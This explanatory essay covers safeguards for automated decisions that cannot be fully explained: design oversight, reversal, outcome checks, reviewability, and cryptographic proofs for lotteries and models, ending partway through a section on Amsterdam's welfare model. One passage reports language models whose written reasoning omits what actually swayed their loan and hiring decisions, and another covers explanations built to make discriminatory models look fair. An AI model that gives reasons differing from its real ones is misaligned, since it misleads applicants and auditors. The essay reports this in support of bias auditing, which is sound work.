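# Keeping automated decisions fair and reversible when they cannot be fully explained

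## Why full explanation is often out of reach, and which safeguards do not depend on it

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or materially influences. Banks use such software to grant or refuse credit, employers use it to screen applicants, and public authorities use it to decide claims for welfare, housing or visas. In some systems the software's output takes effect directly, while in others it goes as a score or recommendation to an official who, at least formally, makes the final decision.

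People who lose a loan or a benefit through an automated decision usually want to know why. Researchers have given most attention to explanations, which are accounts of why a system produced a particular result. (Publishing a system's code or data may not explain any individual case.) For many systems, though, nobody can give a full explanation, and the partial ones available are sometimes wrong. Between them, several lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have therefore proposed three other safeguards: oversight of how an organisation designs and deploys a system, the power to reverse or modify its decisions, and checks on its results.

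### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people it affects, or even its builders, cannot see or understand why it produced a result. Jenna Burrell (2016) traced opacity in machine learning to three sources, and *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) applies the same scheme to whole decision processes.

One reason a full explanation may be out of reach is that a company keeps its data, model or procedures secret to protect its business. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to an outside supplier and counted as protected intellectual property.

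Burrell also pointed to a lack of technical literacy. If a welfare agency posted the source code of its eligibility software online, most claimants could not read it.

The remaining source is the complexity of models learned from data. Walmsley (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* that programmers write the rules in older software, so somebody can in principle inspect the code and derive the output. In machine learning, people supply examples, and the computer works out rules that fit them and revises those rules as more data arrives. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) illustrates Burrell's article with a spam filter, which sorts emails by their header information and key words. An engineer may be able to print every number inside a learned filter and still be unable to explain in ordinary language why it blocked a particular message. Classifiers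 of this sort can also blacklist people.

A court order can end secrecy, and an expert can read code on a claimant's behalf, but neither helps much when even experts cannot follow the model. These sources of opacity can also combine, as when a firm conceals a model that outsiders could not understand anyway. Cobbe and colleagues add "unwitting opacity", an entirely avoidable kind that arises when the people who commission and run a system don't think to write down what they decided.

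### Explanations made after the fact

Developers of complex models usually offer a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure estimates which inputs mattered to a finished output. Two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP, score each input's contribution. Such an explanation can be convincing without being accurate. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) takes up an established distinction between plausibility, meaning that an explanation looks reasonable to a human reader, and faithfulness, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output.

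Researchers do not agree on how to measure an explanation's faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. To state two of these tests, let *s* be the model's score in favour of the output it gave.

- Sufficiency is *s*(whole input) − *s*(named factors only). A small value is good, because the named factors support the output on their own.
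- Comprehensiveness is *s*(whole input) − *s*(everything except the named factors). A large value is good, because the output depended on what the explanation named.

Suppose a model refuses any applicant whose file has either of two defects, and one applicant's file has both. An explanation that names only one defect scores perfectly on sufficiency, because that defect alone leads to refusal, but it scores zero on comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse the applicant if that defect were removed.

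Such choices matter in American lending, where a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons. The official commentary requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses a version of the Shapley method, on which SHAP also draws, to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and lists the factors with the largest shares.

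In the worked example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's score for default risk, and neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the joint effect evenly, so credit history and credit use get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries.

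Suppose an applicant, Ana, has exactly this file and a score 3.5 above the lender's limit. Her credit use looks heavy only because a card company reported an old balance. Correcting that entry would lower her score by 4 and get her the loan. Correcting only one of the two problems in the notice would leave her over the limit. Although the procedure worked as designed, the notice gives Ana no reason to check the entry that matters most. Shanklin and colleagues do not recommend that lenders instead rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, because that method also fails. When either of two defects is enough to cause a penalty, it gives no weight to either.

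Explanations can also be designed to mislead. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of the field, describes experiments on predicting income and reoffending in which LIME and SHAP produced fair-looking explanations for models that discriminated, with little loss of accuracy. According to the review, this "fairwashing" remains possible even when everyone can observe the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly. The review treats this as a limit on what such explanations can guarantee, but still sees practical use for them in audits.

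Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not fully explain their decisions. Research from 2025 found models giving coherent but inconsistent rationales, and found demographic bias in hiring decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for influences that the written reasoning leaves out. Seven models, all from 2025, played the role of loan officer, recruiter or admissions officer. For each possible influence, the program produced two versions of an application, one with the attribute and one without, and compared the decisions. An influence counted as unstated if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the model cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

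On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, five of the seven models approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without citing gender. Three favoured applicants who appeared proficient in English, and two favoured a formal tone. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, the model's reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

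The researchers also planted known biases in one model to test the method. It detected 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all those the model stated openly. The researchers caution that altering an application may change more than the intended attribute, and that a systematic shift justifies further audit but does not prove unlawful discrimination. But the experiment is good evidence against relying on stated reasons alone. It also shows an alternative, since the researchers found these influences by varying the inputs and counting the results.

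### Four safeguards and one refused loan

We can define the safeguards using Ana's refusal as an example. Her bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, and it may have bought the software from a separate developer.

Design oversight means examining a system's purpose, data, rules and testing before and during its use, with the power to change or stop the system. Before the bank switched the system on, an overseer could have asked how old the card balances in the credit files tend to be, why heavy credit use should count so much more against people with short histories, and whether the people in the test data resembled the bank's applicants. Documents and tests can answer such questions without explaining Ana's score. The power to stop the system is essential to this definition. European data protection law requires an impact assessment before high-risk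 processing, but Edwards and Veale (2018) observe in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that the assessment is meant to refine systems, not to halt them.

Reversal means cancelling a decision and restoring the person's position as far as possible. For Ana, that would mean granting the loan, deleting the refusal from the bank's records and perhaps compensating her for any more expensive credit she took in the meantime. If she wanted the money for a flat that someone else has since bought, the bank can't fully restore her position.

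The bank can modify the terms of a decision, for instance by offering Ana a smaller loan, or modify the system so that later decisions differ.

These senses distinguish correcting one case from correcting the rule behind it. If the bank updates Ana's balance and approves her, the card company's faulty reports keep arriving and the next customer with that card is refused for the same reason. If the bank repairs the data feed, it protects the next customer but does nothing for people it turned away last year. To help them, it has to review old cases, which requires the inputs and the model version it used at the time. Walmsley suggests linking the two levels by feeding each successful challenge back into a learning system as an error signal. He concedes that this is harder where the parties have opposing aims, as a court and a defendant do. A system that learned only from challenges would also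 learn nothing about people who never complained.

An outcome check fills that gap by measuring a system's results, such as its error rates for different groups, without looking inside the system. For example, the bank could run its software on 2,000 old loans, 1,000 from each of two groups, that borrowers have since repaid or defaulted on.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 900 | 800 |
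| Borrowers who defaulted | 100 | 200 |
| Good payers the software would refuse | 45 (5%) | 120 (15%) |
| Defaulters the software would accept | 55 (55%) | 80 (40%) |
| Refusals that would be correct | 45 of 90 (50%) | 120 of 240 (50%) |

Under the definitions in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018), refusing a good payer is a false positive and accepting a defaulter is a false negative. Moving the limit on the score reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Here a reliable borrower in group B is three times as likely to be wrongly refused, which nobody could see from Ana's file or from any explanation of her score.

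The bank could answer that a refusal is right half the time in both groups. Both descriptions are true, and simple arithmetic shows why they conflict:

refused good payers ÷ all good payers = (defaulters ÷ good payers) × (wrong refusals ÷ right refusals) × (defaulters refused ÷ all defaulters)

The middle ratio on the right is 1 for both groups. The first ratio is 1/9 for group A and 1/4 for group B, because more people in group B defaulted. As long as that difference persists and the software makes some wrong refusals, the bank cannot equalise the reliability of refusals, the false positive rate and the false negative rate all at once. The same conflict arose in a well-known American dispute over software that predicts reoffending. Critics showed that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to receive a medium or high risk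 rating. The developers replied that equal scores meant broadly equal rates of reoffending in both groups.

An outcome check therefore needs a standard chosen beforehand. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, argues more generally that accountability can verify compliance with principles once people have settled them, but cannot supply the principles. The check is also limited by its data, because records of old loans cover only people the bank accepted. Scantamburlo and colleagues stress that past error rates are a guide to future ones only if future applicants come from the same population.

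A change in the law can also remove this safeguard. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule under which it will no longer use statistical analysis of disparate impact to identify discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Lenders must still send applicants the reasons for a refusal, as Shanklin and colleagues note. Ana therefore still has a right under the act to a notice, though it may omit the decisive entry, and the regulator no longer uses the kind of test that could reveal the pattern in the table.

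### From explaining decisions to reviewing them

The case for these safeguards began as a criticism of rights to an explanation. Just before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, technology law and policy specialists Edwards and Veale doubted that it contained a firm right to an explanation. They argued that even a firm right would achieve less than its supporters hoped.

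Edwards and Veale argue first that a right to explanation burdens individuals, who must suspect a problem, request an explanation, understand it and then bring a challenge. Few people had ever used the simpler right to see their own data, and those who used it well were mostly journalists and insiders. Second, the explanation may not help. Most discriminatory systems contain no rule that mentions race or sex, and the bias may appear only when someone looks at all the users together, which never happens in individual challenges. Third, the explanation comes after the harm. Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right seems to offer a remedy but changes nothing, and compare it with consent to privacy policies that hardly anyone reads.

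"Enslaving the Algorithm" would keep the right to an explanation as one tool among several and aim for what its subtitle calls a "right to better decisions". It favours impact assessments and possibly certification before deployment, and would let organisations bring complaints on behalf of whole groups. It has reservations about certification because firms pay for their own privacy seals, and one prominent scheme, TrustE, had a long history of overlooking breaches by its members.

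The philosopher Walmsley argues that a person can challenge a decision as mistaken or unfair without knowing exactly how a system reached it. He tentatively suggests that contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered, may serve the same aims as transparency, such as fairness and impartiality, where transparency is unattainable. He describes three routes to contestability: a human who weighs the software's output with other evidence, consultation of users during development, and the error signals mentioned above. He also notes that bias against a category of people can in principle be proved statistically, whereas an institution can usually find some plausible defence of a single unfair decision. Contestability and outcome checks therefore compensate for each other's weaknesses.

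Someone reconsidering an output that nobody can explain still needs something to examine. Cobbe and colleagues propose "reviewability", which they model on English administrative law. That law has long dealt with the opacity of human officials, who have no general duty to give reasons. A court reviewing an official's decision asks whether the process was lawful, for example whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. It does not generally ask whether the outcome was right. A reviewer can assess an automated system in the same way by examining the factors its designer selected, the training data, the data entered for the case and how staff used the output.

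For this the organisation must have kept records, and Cobbe and colleagues set out what to record at four stages:

- commissioning, which covers the system's purpose, impact assessment and procurement;
- model building, from the collection of data to testing;
- decision-making, including the inputs, the outputs and what followed from each decision;
- investigation, meaning audits and disclosures.

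They insist on records of what staff did in practice, since daily work tends to depart from the manual. They also advise against recording everything, because too many files can make the relevant one hard to find and expose private details about the people in them. They accept that records achieve little unless somebody has the power to act on them.

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group set up by the European Commission, take a similar position. When an output cannot be explained, the guidelines call for other measures, including traceability and auditability. Traceability means documenting the data, labelling, algorithms and resulting decisions so that an auditor can later find where something went wrong. However, in a passage that Walmsley quotes, the guidelines still require an "explicable" decision-making process for effective redress, along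 with an identifiable body that answers for the decision.

### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, rejects the premise of this argument. In the 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she urges organisations that decide on loans or liberty to choose interpretable models from the start, rather than adopt models they cannot fully explain and then look for ways to manage the problem. An interpretable model is one that people can follow directly, such as a scorecard that adds a few points for each item in a file. On this view, a post-hoc explanation is a second model that approximates the first and can differ from it.

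Credit scoring favours Rudin's argument. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) describes a long tradition of compact scoring models in lending and several modern methods that learn short scorecards with whole-number points from data. It also cites a finding that LIME and SHAP explanations in credit scoring become less stable as the two outcomes become more unequal in number. Lenders often face this imbalance because most borrowers repay. Modern scorecards also learn from data, which weakens one reply to Rudin. The reply, which Walmsley takes from the philosopher Scott Robbins, is that organisations turn to machine learning because they do not know in advance which factors matter.

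A better reply is that Rudin's proposal removes only one of Burrell's three sources of opacity. A bank can keep a ten-line scorecard secret, and some applicants will not understand it if they see it. A readable model can also make bad decisions. A scorecard would still count Ana's outdated balance against her, though she would find the entry sooner if she could see the scorecard. A scorecard could just as easily produce the unequal error rates in the table. Some systems, including language models, also do tasks that no one can currently reduce to a short list of points.

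So the objection holds for a large class of decisions, but the safeguards are still necessary. The objection also gives the people who oversee a system's design a reason to ask whether a simple model would predict about as well. If it would, choosing an opaque one needs a justification, which they should demand before the system goes into use.

### How much information a challenge needs

The other main objection is that contesting a decision itself requires an explanation. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reports this argument from the legal scholar Claudio Sarra. In his view, contesting a decision is an "articulate act of defense", which takes more than voicing disagreement or asking for a human. The person has to make arguments, and to do that they need to know how the system reached the decision and what justifies it in their case. Without an exchange of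 arguments between the person and whoever controls the system, a human in the process adds little. The paper's own framework for contestable systems, drawn from a literature review, includes explanations among its five features.

*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) accepts that people need a good explanation to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, but argues that the explanation does not settle the challenge, because knowing a system's logic does not by itself show whether the organisation followed the applicable rules. Its example is Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Lufthansa first responded that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The German competition authority held that this made no difference, and cleared the airline because booking and price records showed that the cheaper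 fare classes were selling out and that the price range within each class was comparable to that of earlier years.

Aler Tubella and colleagues propose writing legal requirements in advance as precise, checkable conditions. When someone contests a decision, a reviewer tests the recorded events against those conditions, using the version of the software that made the decision. The researchers expect this to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on facts outside the system.

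How much information a challenge needs therefore depends on its ground. Every challenger must know that an automated decision was made and who is responsible for it. To show that a fact is wrong, Ana also needs the data the bank held about her, including entries that its notice left out. To show that the bank broke its own rules or the law, she needs the rule and the records, or a reviewer with access to both. A claim of discrimination against a group requires error rates across many applicants, which an organisation or a regulator can obtain far more easily than she can. None of these challenges requires her to know how the model combined its inputs.

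Sarra's objection is strongest when the data are right and the bank has followed its rules, but Ana complains that the result is unreasonable for someone in her situation. She needs reasons to argue against, and there may be no explanation of the model's decision that anyone can trust. In human review, a person with authority to change an automated decision reconsiders it. A loan officer who decides the case afresh can give their own reasons, which Ana can dispute. The GDPR provides a right to human intervention in some cases, but the remedy depends on the officer really deciding afresh, and experiments show that human reviewers often miss a model's errors.

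Much also depends on who loses when the information is missing. Edwards and Veale describe a 1993 Scottish case, *Northern Metco Estates v Perth & Kinross District Council*, about compensation for land that a public authority had acquired compulsorily. One figure in the valuation came from a complex computer system, and the tribunal had little evidence of how the system had calculated it. The tribunal disregarded the figure without ordering anyone to explain the software.

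## Proving that an undisclosed rule was followed in the US visa lottery

Some automated decisions are supposed to be made by chance, so there are no reasons to explain. Each year the United States offers 50,000 permanent residence visas to people from countries that have sent it few immigrants, and the State Department picks the candidates by lottery. It draws about 100,000 winners, who can then apply for a visa, though nearly half never receive one. Entrants who lose may still want to know whether the draw was random, which it was not in 2011.

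### The draw of May 2011

American law requires the department to issue these visas "strictly in a random order". Under its regulations, software numbers the entries for each region, puts the numbers into random order and selects from the top of the new list. For the 2012 programme, people could enter online for thirty days from 5 October 2010. Almost 15 million did, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's earlier ruling in the same case gives 19 million, but IEEE Spectrum's *US Diversity Visa Lottery Programming Problem* gives 14.7 million, which supports the lower figure.

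The department posted the results on 1 May 2011. Over the next few days 1,962,931 people looked up their entries, and 22,316 of them learned that they had won. On an immigration forum, winners and losers began to compare the dates they had filed. One user from Ukraine remarked on 2 May that all the winners seemed to have filed on 5 or 6 October. Those two days supplied 98% of the winners, compared with the roughly 7% expected if entries had arrived evenly over the thirty days.

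On 5 May the U.S. Department of State closed the results page, and on 13 May it announced that the draw was invalid. Its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) rescinded every winner's notice and promised a new draw from the original entries. The department published the new results on 15 July.

The fault lay in a new program that was meant to shuffle the numbered entries but, as the appeals court put it, "didn't randomize". It took entries in the order the database had stored them, which was nearly the order of arrival. The remaining 2% of winners were selected because the database left gaps on the disk when entries came in too fast, then filled those gaps with entries that arrived later in the month.

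The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) traces how this program came into use. For years the consular technology office had successfully shuffled entries with an off-the-shelf statistics package. In November 2010, when the entry period had ended or was about to end, its managers asked a contractor to write a replacement. The contractor's tests checked that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct. A program that took the first people in the queue would pass both tests. The same company wrote, tested and ran the software. The office's independent validation team took no part, and senior staff in the Visa Office learned of the change only after the draw had failed.

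The department therefore could have exercised design oversight but did not. Running a trial draw and comparing the winners' filing dates with everyone else's would have exposed the error before applicants saw any results. Applicants who lost later made that comparison themselves, without access to the code.

### The people who had already won

Because the department still had every entry, it could return millions of people to the position they were in before 1 May. But many of the 22,316 had already acted on the news that they had won. Some had quit jobs, sold land or turned down business opportunities. Others had married so that a partner could come too, or had paid fees and filed their visa applications. On 16 June one of them, Ilya Smirnov, sued on behalf of the whole group to make the department honour the first draw. The plaintiffs estimated each member's chance of winning again at about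 two-thirds of one per cent.

Their lawyers argued that the first draw had been random in the dictionary sense, since nobody had intended the outcome. The district court replied that Congress had used the word as statisticians do, to mean equal chances, and that most entrants had had no chance. The plaintiffs also proposed that the department keep them and either draw only 78,000 more names or hold a full second draw, approving 122,000 people in all. The judge accepted that reasonable people could disagree about such options but held that the choice belonged to the department. She also pointed out that about 78,000 other people had won the first draw without finding out. The plaintiffs differed from them only in having checked the website in time, which favoured people with easy access to the internet.

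She dismissed the case on 14 July. Most of the plaintiffs lost the second draw, whose results came out the next day.

On appeal, Smirnov argued estoppel, a doctrine that can hold a party to something on which others have relied. The appeals court rejected the argument in July 2012 because estoppel against the government requires "affirmative misconduct", and careless testing was at most negligence. By then there was also a second set of winners, and taking away their places would have been at least as unfair to them as the first cancellation had been to the plaintiffs.

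The department was right to void the draw, since letting it stand would have kept millions of people out of a lottery they had properly entered. But its error harmed the 22,316. Their lawsuit asked for their places back, not for compensation, so the rulings don't settle what an agency should owe to someone who sells land because of its mistake. The department limited the damage by closing the page quickly. If the page had stayed open for a month, many more of the 100,000 winners would have begun to rearrange their lives.

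### Whether publishing the code would have helped

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, take this lottery as their main example. They are computer scientists and lawyers, and they want organisations to be able to demonstrate procedural regularity, which means that they decided every case by the same rule, fixed in advance. They break it down into four conditions:

- the organisation used the same rule for each decision;
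- it had fully specified and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect;
- anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision;
- no interested party controls any random input.

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing the source code, an obvious way to check these conditions, is often neither sufficient nor necessary.

"Accountable Algorithms" argues that disclosing a program's code is not enough to show that an agency followed its rule. Even experts often fail to predict what a program will do, and it is mathematically impossible to devise a general procedure that determines, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. With machine learning, the code shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned from the data. Even when a program is perfectly clear, people can't tell from the code whether the agency ran it on their case.

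Randomness makes this last doubt worse. According to Kroll and colleagues, the lottery software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so each run produced different winners. An official could run such a program repeatedly until a friend's name came up, then publish that list. It would still be a list that the genuine code could have produced.

Publishing the entries as well would allow a fuller check, but many entrants do not want anyone to know that they applied. Some winners risk reprisals at home from people who think winning means they secretly work for the United States. In other settings, the rule itself has to stay secret. For example, if a tax authority published its warning signs of evasion, evaders would learn what to avoid.

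Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is often unnecessary because an organisation can prove particular facts about a file without showing it. They still call transparency helpful in many cases. The 2011 lottery may have been one of them, since a competent programmer who read the new software might well have noticed that it selected from the original numbering.

### A lottery with five applicants and two visas

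Kroll and colleagues propose combining three tools. To see how they work together, suppose that Amir, Bela, Chidi, Dana and Emil apply, in that order, for two visas. The rule assigns a digit to each of the ten possible pairs of winners.

| Digit | Winners | Digit | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Amir, Bela | 5 | Bela, Dana |
| 1 | Amir, Chidi | 6 | Bela, Emil |
| 2 | Amir, Dana | 7 | Chidi, Dana |
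| 3 | Amir, Emil | 8 | Chidi, Emil |
| 4 | Bela, Chidi | 9 | Dana, Emil |

Everyone appears in four of the ten pairs, so with a random digit each applicant has a 40% chance.

Before applications open, the department makes a cryptographic commitment to this rule, which works like a sealed envelope. It adds a long random number, called the opening key, to the file containing the rule and puts both through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. It then publishes the string. In practice, nobody can work out the file from the string or find another file and key that produce the same string. If a court later orders the department to produce the rule and the key, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that this is the rule the department committed to. Ordinary computer logs would not be enough, because whoever controls the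 machine can rewrite them. When applications close, the department commits to the list of names in the same way.

The next step is to generate the seed, the random value that determines the draw. The department has sealed a digit in advance, say 3, and an independent charity has sealed another, say 9. At a public ceremony, someone draws a numbered ball, which also shows 3. The department and the charity then open their envelopes. The three digits add up to 15, and the last digit of that sum, 5, is the seed, so Bela and Dana win. If even one of the three digits is random and independent of the others, every seed from 0 to 9 is equally likely. The department and the charity must seal their digits beforehand because either could choose the winners if it could pick its digit after seeing the other two.

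A lottery with millions of entries has too many combinations to list, so its software would expand the seed into a long series of numbers, give one to each entry and sort the entries by number. The same seed always yields the same series, so an auditor can repeat the draw exactly. Kroll and colleagues suggest building the seed from several sources, because each can fail. For example, researchers found bias in the 1969 lottery that chose American men for military service by birthday, and an employee of an American lottery association went to prison for rigging its draws.

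The remaining tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The department makes separate commitments to the rule, the inputs (here the names and the seed) and the outcome. It then proves that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed inputs, gives the sealed outcome. Each applicant can check the proof without seeing the others' names.

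### How anyone can check a sum without seeing the numbers

Many current systems rely on a procedure called sumcheck, which *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full. To see why cheating fails, suppose the department has to prove that it awarded exactly two visas among five applicants. It writes 1 for each winner and 0 for everyone else, adds three zeros to bring the list to eight entries, and commits to the result, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

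1. The department states the total of each half of the list, 2 and 0. The checker confirms that these add up to 2.
2. The checker picks a random number *r*, say 7. The department now folds the list in half: it multiplies each number in the first half by 1 − *r*, multiplies its counterpart in the second half by *r*, and adds the two. The new list is 0, −6, 0, −6.
3. If the stated totals were true, the new list must add up to (1 − 7) × 2 + 7 × 0 = −12, as it does. The checker does not see the list, so the department has to prove this new total in the same way, by stating the totals of its halves and folding again.
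4. After three folds a single number remains, and the department proves from its original commitment that this number is correct.

Suppose the department had secretly given Emil a visa too. The true totals of the halves are then 2 and 1, so to claim two visas the department must misstate at least one of them. If it again says 2 and 0, the folded list should add up to −12, but it really adds up to (1 − 7) × 2 + 7 × 1 = −5. To hide this, the department must lie about the next pair of totals, and so on until the last number, which will contradict the commitment. The first lie would survive only if the checker happened to pick *r* = 0, and real systems draw *r* from so large a range that the chance of this is negligible.

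Each fold halves the list, so a billion entries need only about thirty rounds. Checking therefore takes little computation, although the prover still has to work through every entry. The half-totals in this example reveal that both winners were among the first four applicants. A zero-knowledge version masks such messages with random values.

### What a valid proof leaves open

These tools would make it very hard for the department to rewrite the rule after learning who had applied, rerun the draw until it liked the result, or announce different winners. They guard against a dishonest operator, but the 2011 failure happened because the State Department's contractor was careless, and the tools alone would not have prevented it. Suppose the program in the five-person lottery has a bug and returns Amir and Bela for every seed. The department could seal that program, conduct the ceremony correctly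 and issue a valid proof that the sealed program produced the announced result.

Kroll and colleagues therefore also want an oversight body to check that the sealed code carries out the statute. They describe software verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification, and warn that the specification may itself be mistaken or unlawful. Anyone could find a bug this crude without such a proof, by running the program with two or three different seeds and seeing the same two names each time.

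A proof also cannot show that its inputs are true. Ana's bank, from the previous section, could prove that its sealed model refused her based on the data in her file, even though the card balance in that file was out of date. In the lottery, the department could add invented applicants and give their visas to whomever it chose. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to methods from electronic voting that could solve it, though not easily.

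The larger limit of procedural regularity is that it does not make a rule good policy, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. A lottery that openly gave both visas to the first two applicants would satisfy all four conditions. An agency can also apply a rule consistently and still break the law, as an Australian agency did in the Robodebt scheme.

They do think proofs can address some questions of substance, provided someone first defines the property exactly. A lender could prove that its model would have given an applicant the same score if the file had recorded a different gender. That would rule out direct use of gender, but not the use of other entries that are correlated with it, such as a break in employment. Detecting this indirect use requires an outcome check.

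The scheme gives a person contesting a decision unaltered evidence. A court that opens the envelopes gets the rule and the data as they stood on the day.

### Proofs about machine-learning models

In 2017 this was mostly a proposal for ordinary software. Researchers have since applied it to learned models, where the secret is the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. A company commits to its parameters and attaches to each output a proof that the committed model produced it. A regulator who had approved a model could then be sure that the company had not secretly replaced it with a cheaper one.

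The company does almost all of the extra computation. Sanjaya and colleagues timed a prover called zkGPT on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Producing the response for 64 tokens (words or parts of words) took 94.55 milliseconds, and proving it took 147.7 seconds, about 1,600 times as long. They made proving up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the proof into linked parts and computing them in parallel. Proving is slow because the proof must cover every intermediate value in the calculation, using a form of arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for.

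*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the performance figures that developers report. The systems ran on different hardware and at different security levels, so the figures give only a rough idea of scale.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | one pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | one step of fine-tuning (further training) | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
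| zkLLMPoT | most of one 512-token test of a trained model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| Attestable | text as the model generates it | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token |

Checking a proof is far quicker than producing one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters, where producing a proof took 388.3 seconds and checking it took 2.36 seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove that a sealed model achieves a stated score on given texts, so an auditor can check the model's outcomes without seeing the model. The largest model in this literature is DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the paper's framework can support DeepSeek-V3 while the proof stays the same size.

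Such proofs have not become a normal part of commercial services. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them, and judged the overhead for the largest models to be orders of magnitude too high. The speed that Attestable's vendor reports suggests that the overhead may soon be acceptable for medium-sized models. Meanwhile, companies can run a model inside a sealed area of a processor, which certifies what program it ran. This is much faster, but the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections before.

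Decisions about loans or benefits often come from much smaller models, and for these researchers have proved fairness properties too. The usual one is statistical parity, which compares how often two groups receive the favourable result:

gap = | share of group A approved − share of group B approved |

In the previous section's loan example, the software would accept 91% of group A and 76% of group B, a gap of 15 percentage points. One way to prove the gap for a secret model is to prove every decision on a test set, but this is slow. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts the time for an earlier method of this kind at 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters. The paper instead derives an upper limit on the gap from the model's parameters and a few summary figures about the population, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes. Proving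 this limit for a network with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds. The limit holds for any set of applicants that fits the summary figures, whereas a result from one test set may not carry over to other people. The guarantee does not apply if the figures describe the applicants badly.

In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) measured the gap directly on American mortgage applications from 2022. They divided 32,768 applications into 32 batches and proved each batch in under four seconds. The combined result came within 0.0029 of the gap in the full set of test data. In their design, a bank first commits to its data, and a random value then picks the applications to test, so the bank cannot select a favorable sample. The random value serves the same purpose as the seed in the visa lottery, although the trial used a fixed, published value and left the tamper-resistant version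 for later.

During the work, the software read a placeholder code in the mortgage data as a real number, which distorted the fairness figure. The researchers found the error because it also made a proof fail. A smaller error of the same kind could have produced a valid proof of a wrong number. Even a correct figure for statistical parity does not measure how many reliable borrowers the model turns away, because it counts approvals regardless of who would have repaid.

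## Testing before deployment in Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

When Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, it chose to judge fairness by the model's mistakes, which statistical parity ignores. The city began designing the model in 2019, tested it for bias, corrected it and tried it on real applicants in 2023. It abandoned the model that November because of its results on those applications. The city also let outsiders see exactly how the model worked by giving several versions to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, who published their investigation in 2025.

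### The caseworkers and the model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send a suspicious one to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which first appeared in MIT Technology Review.

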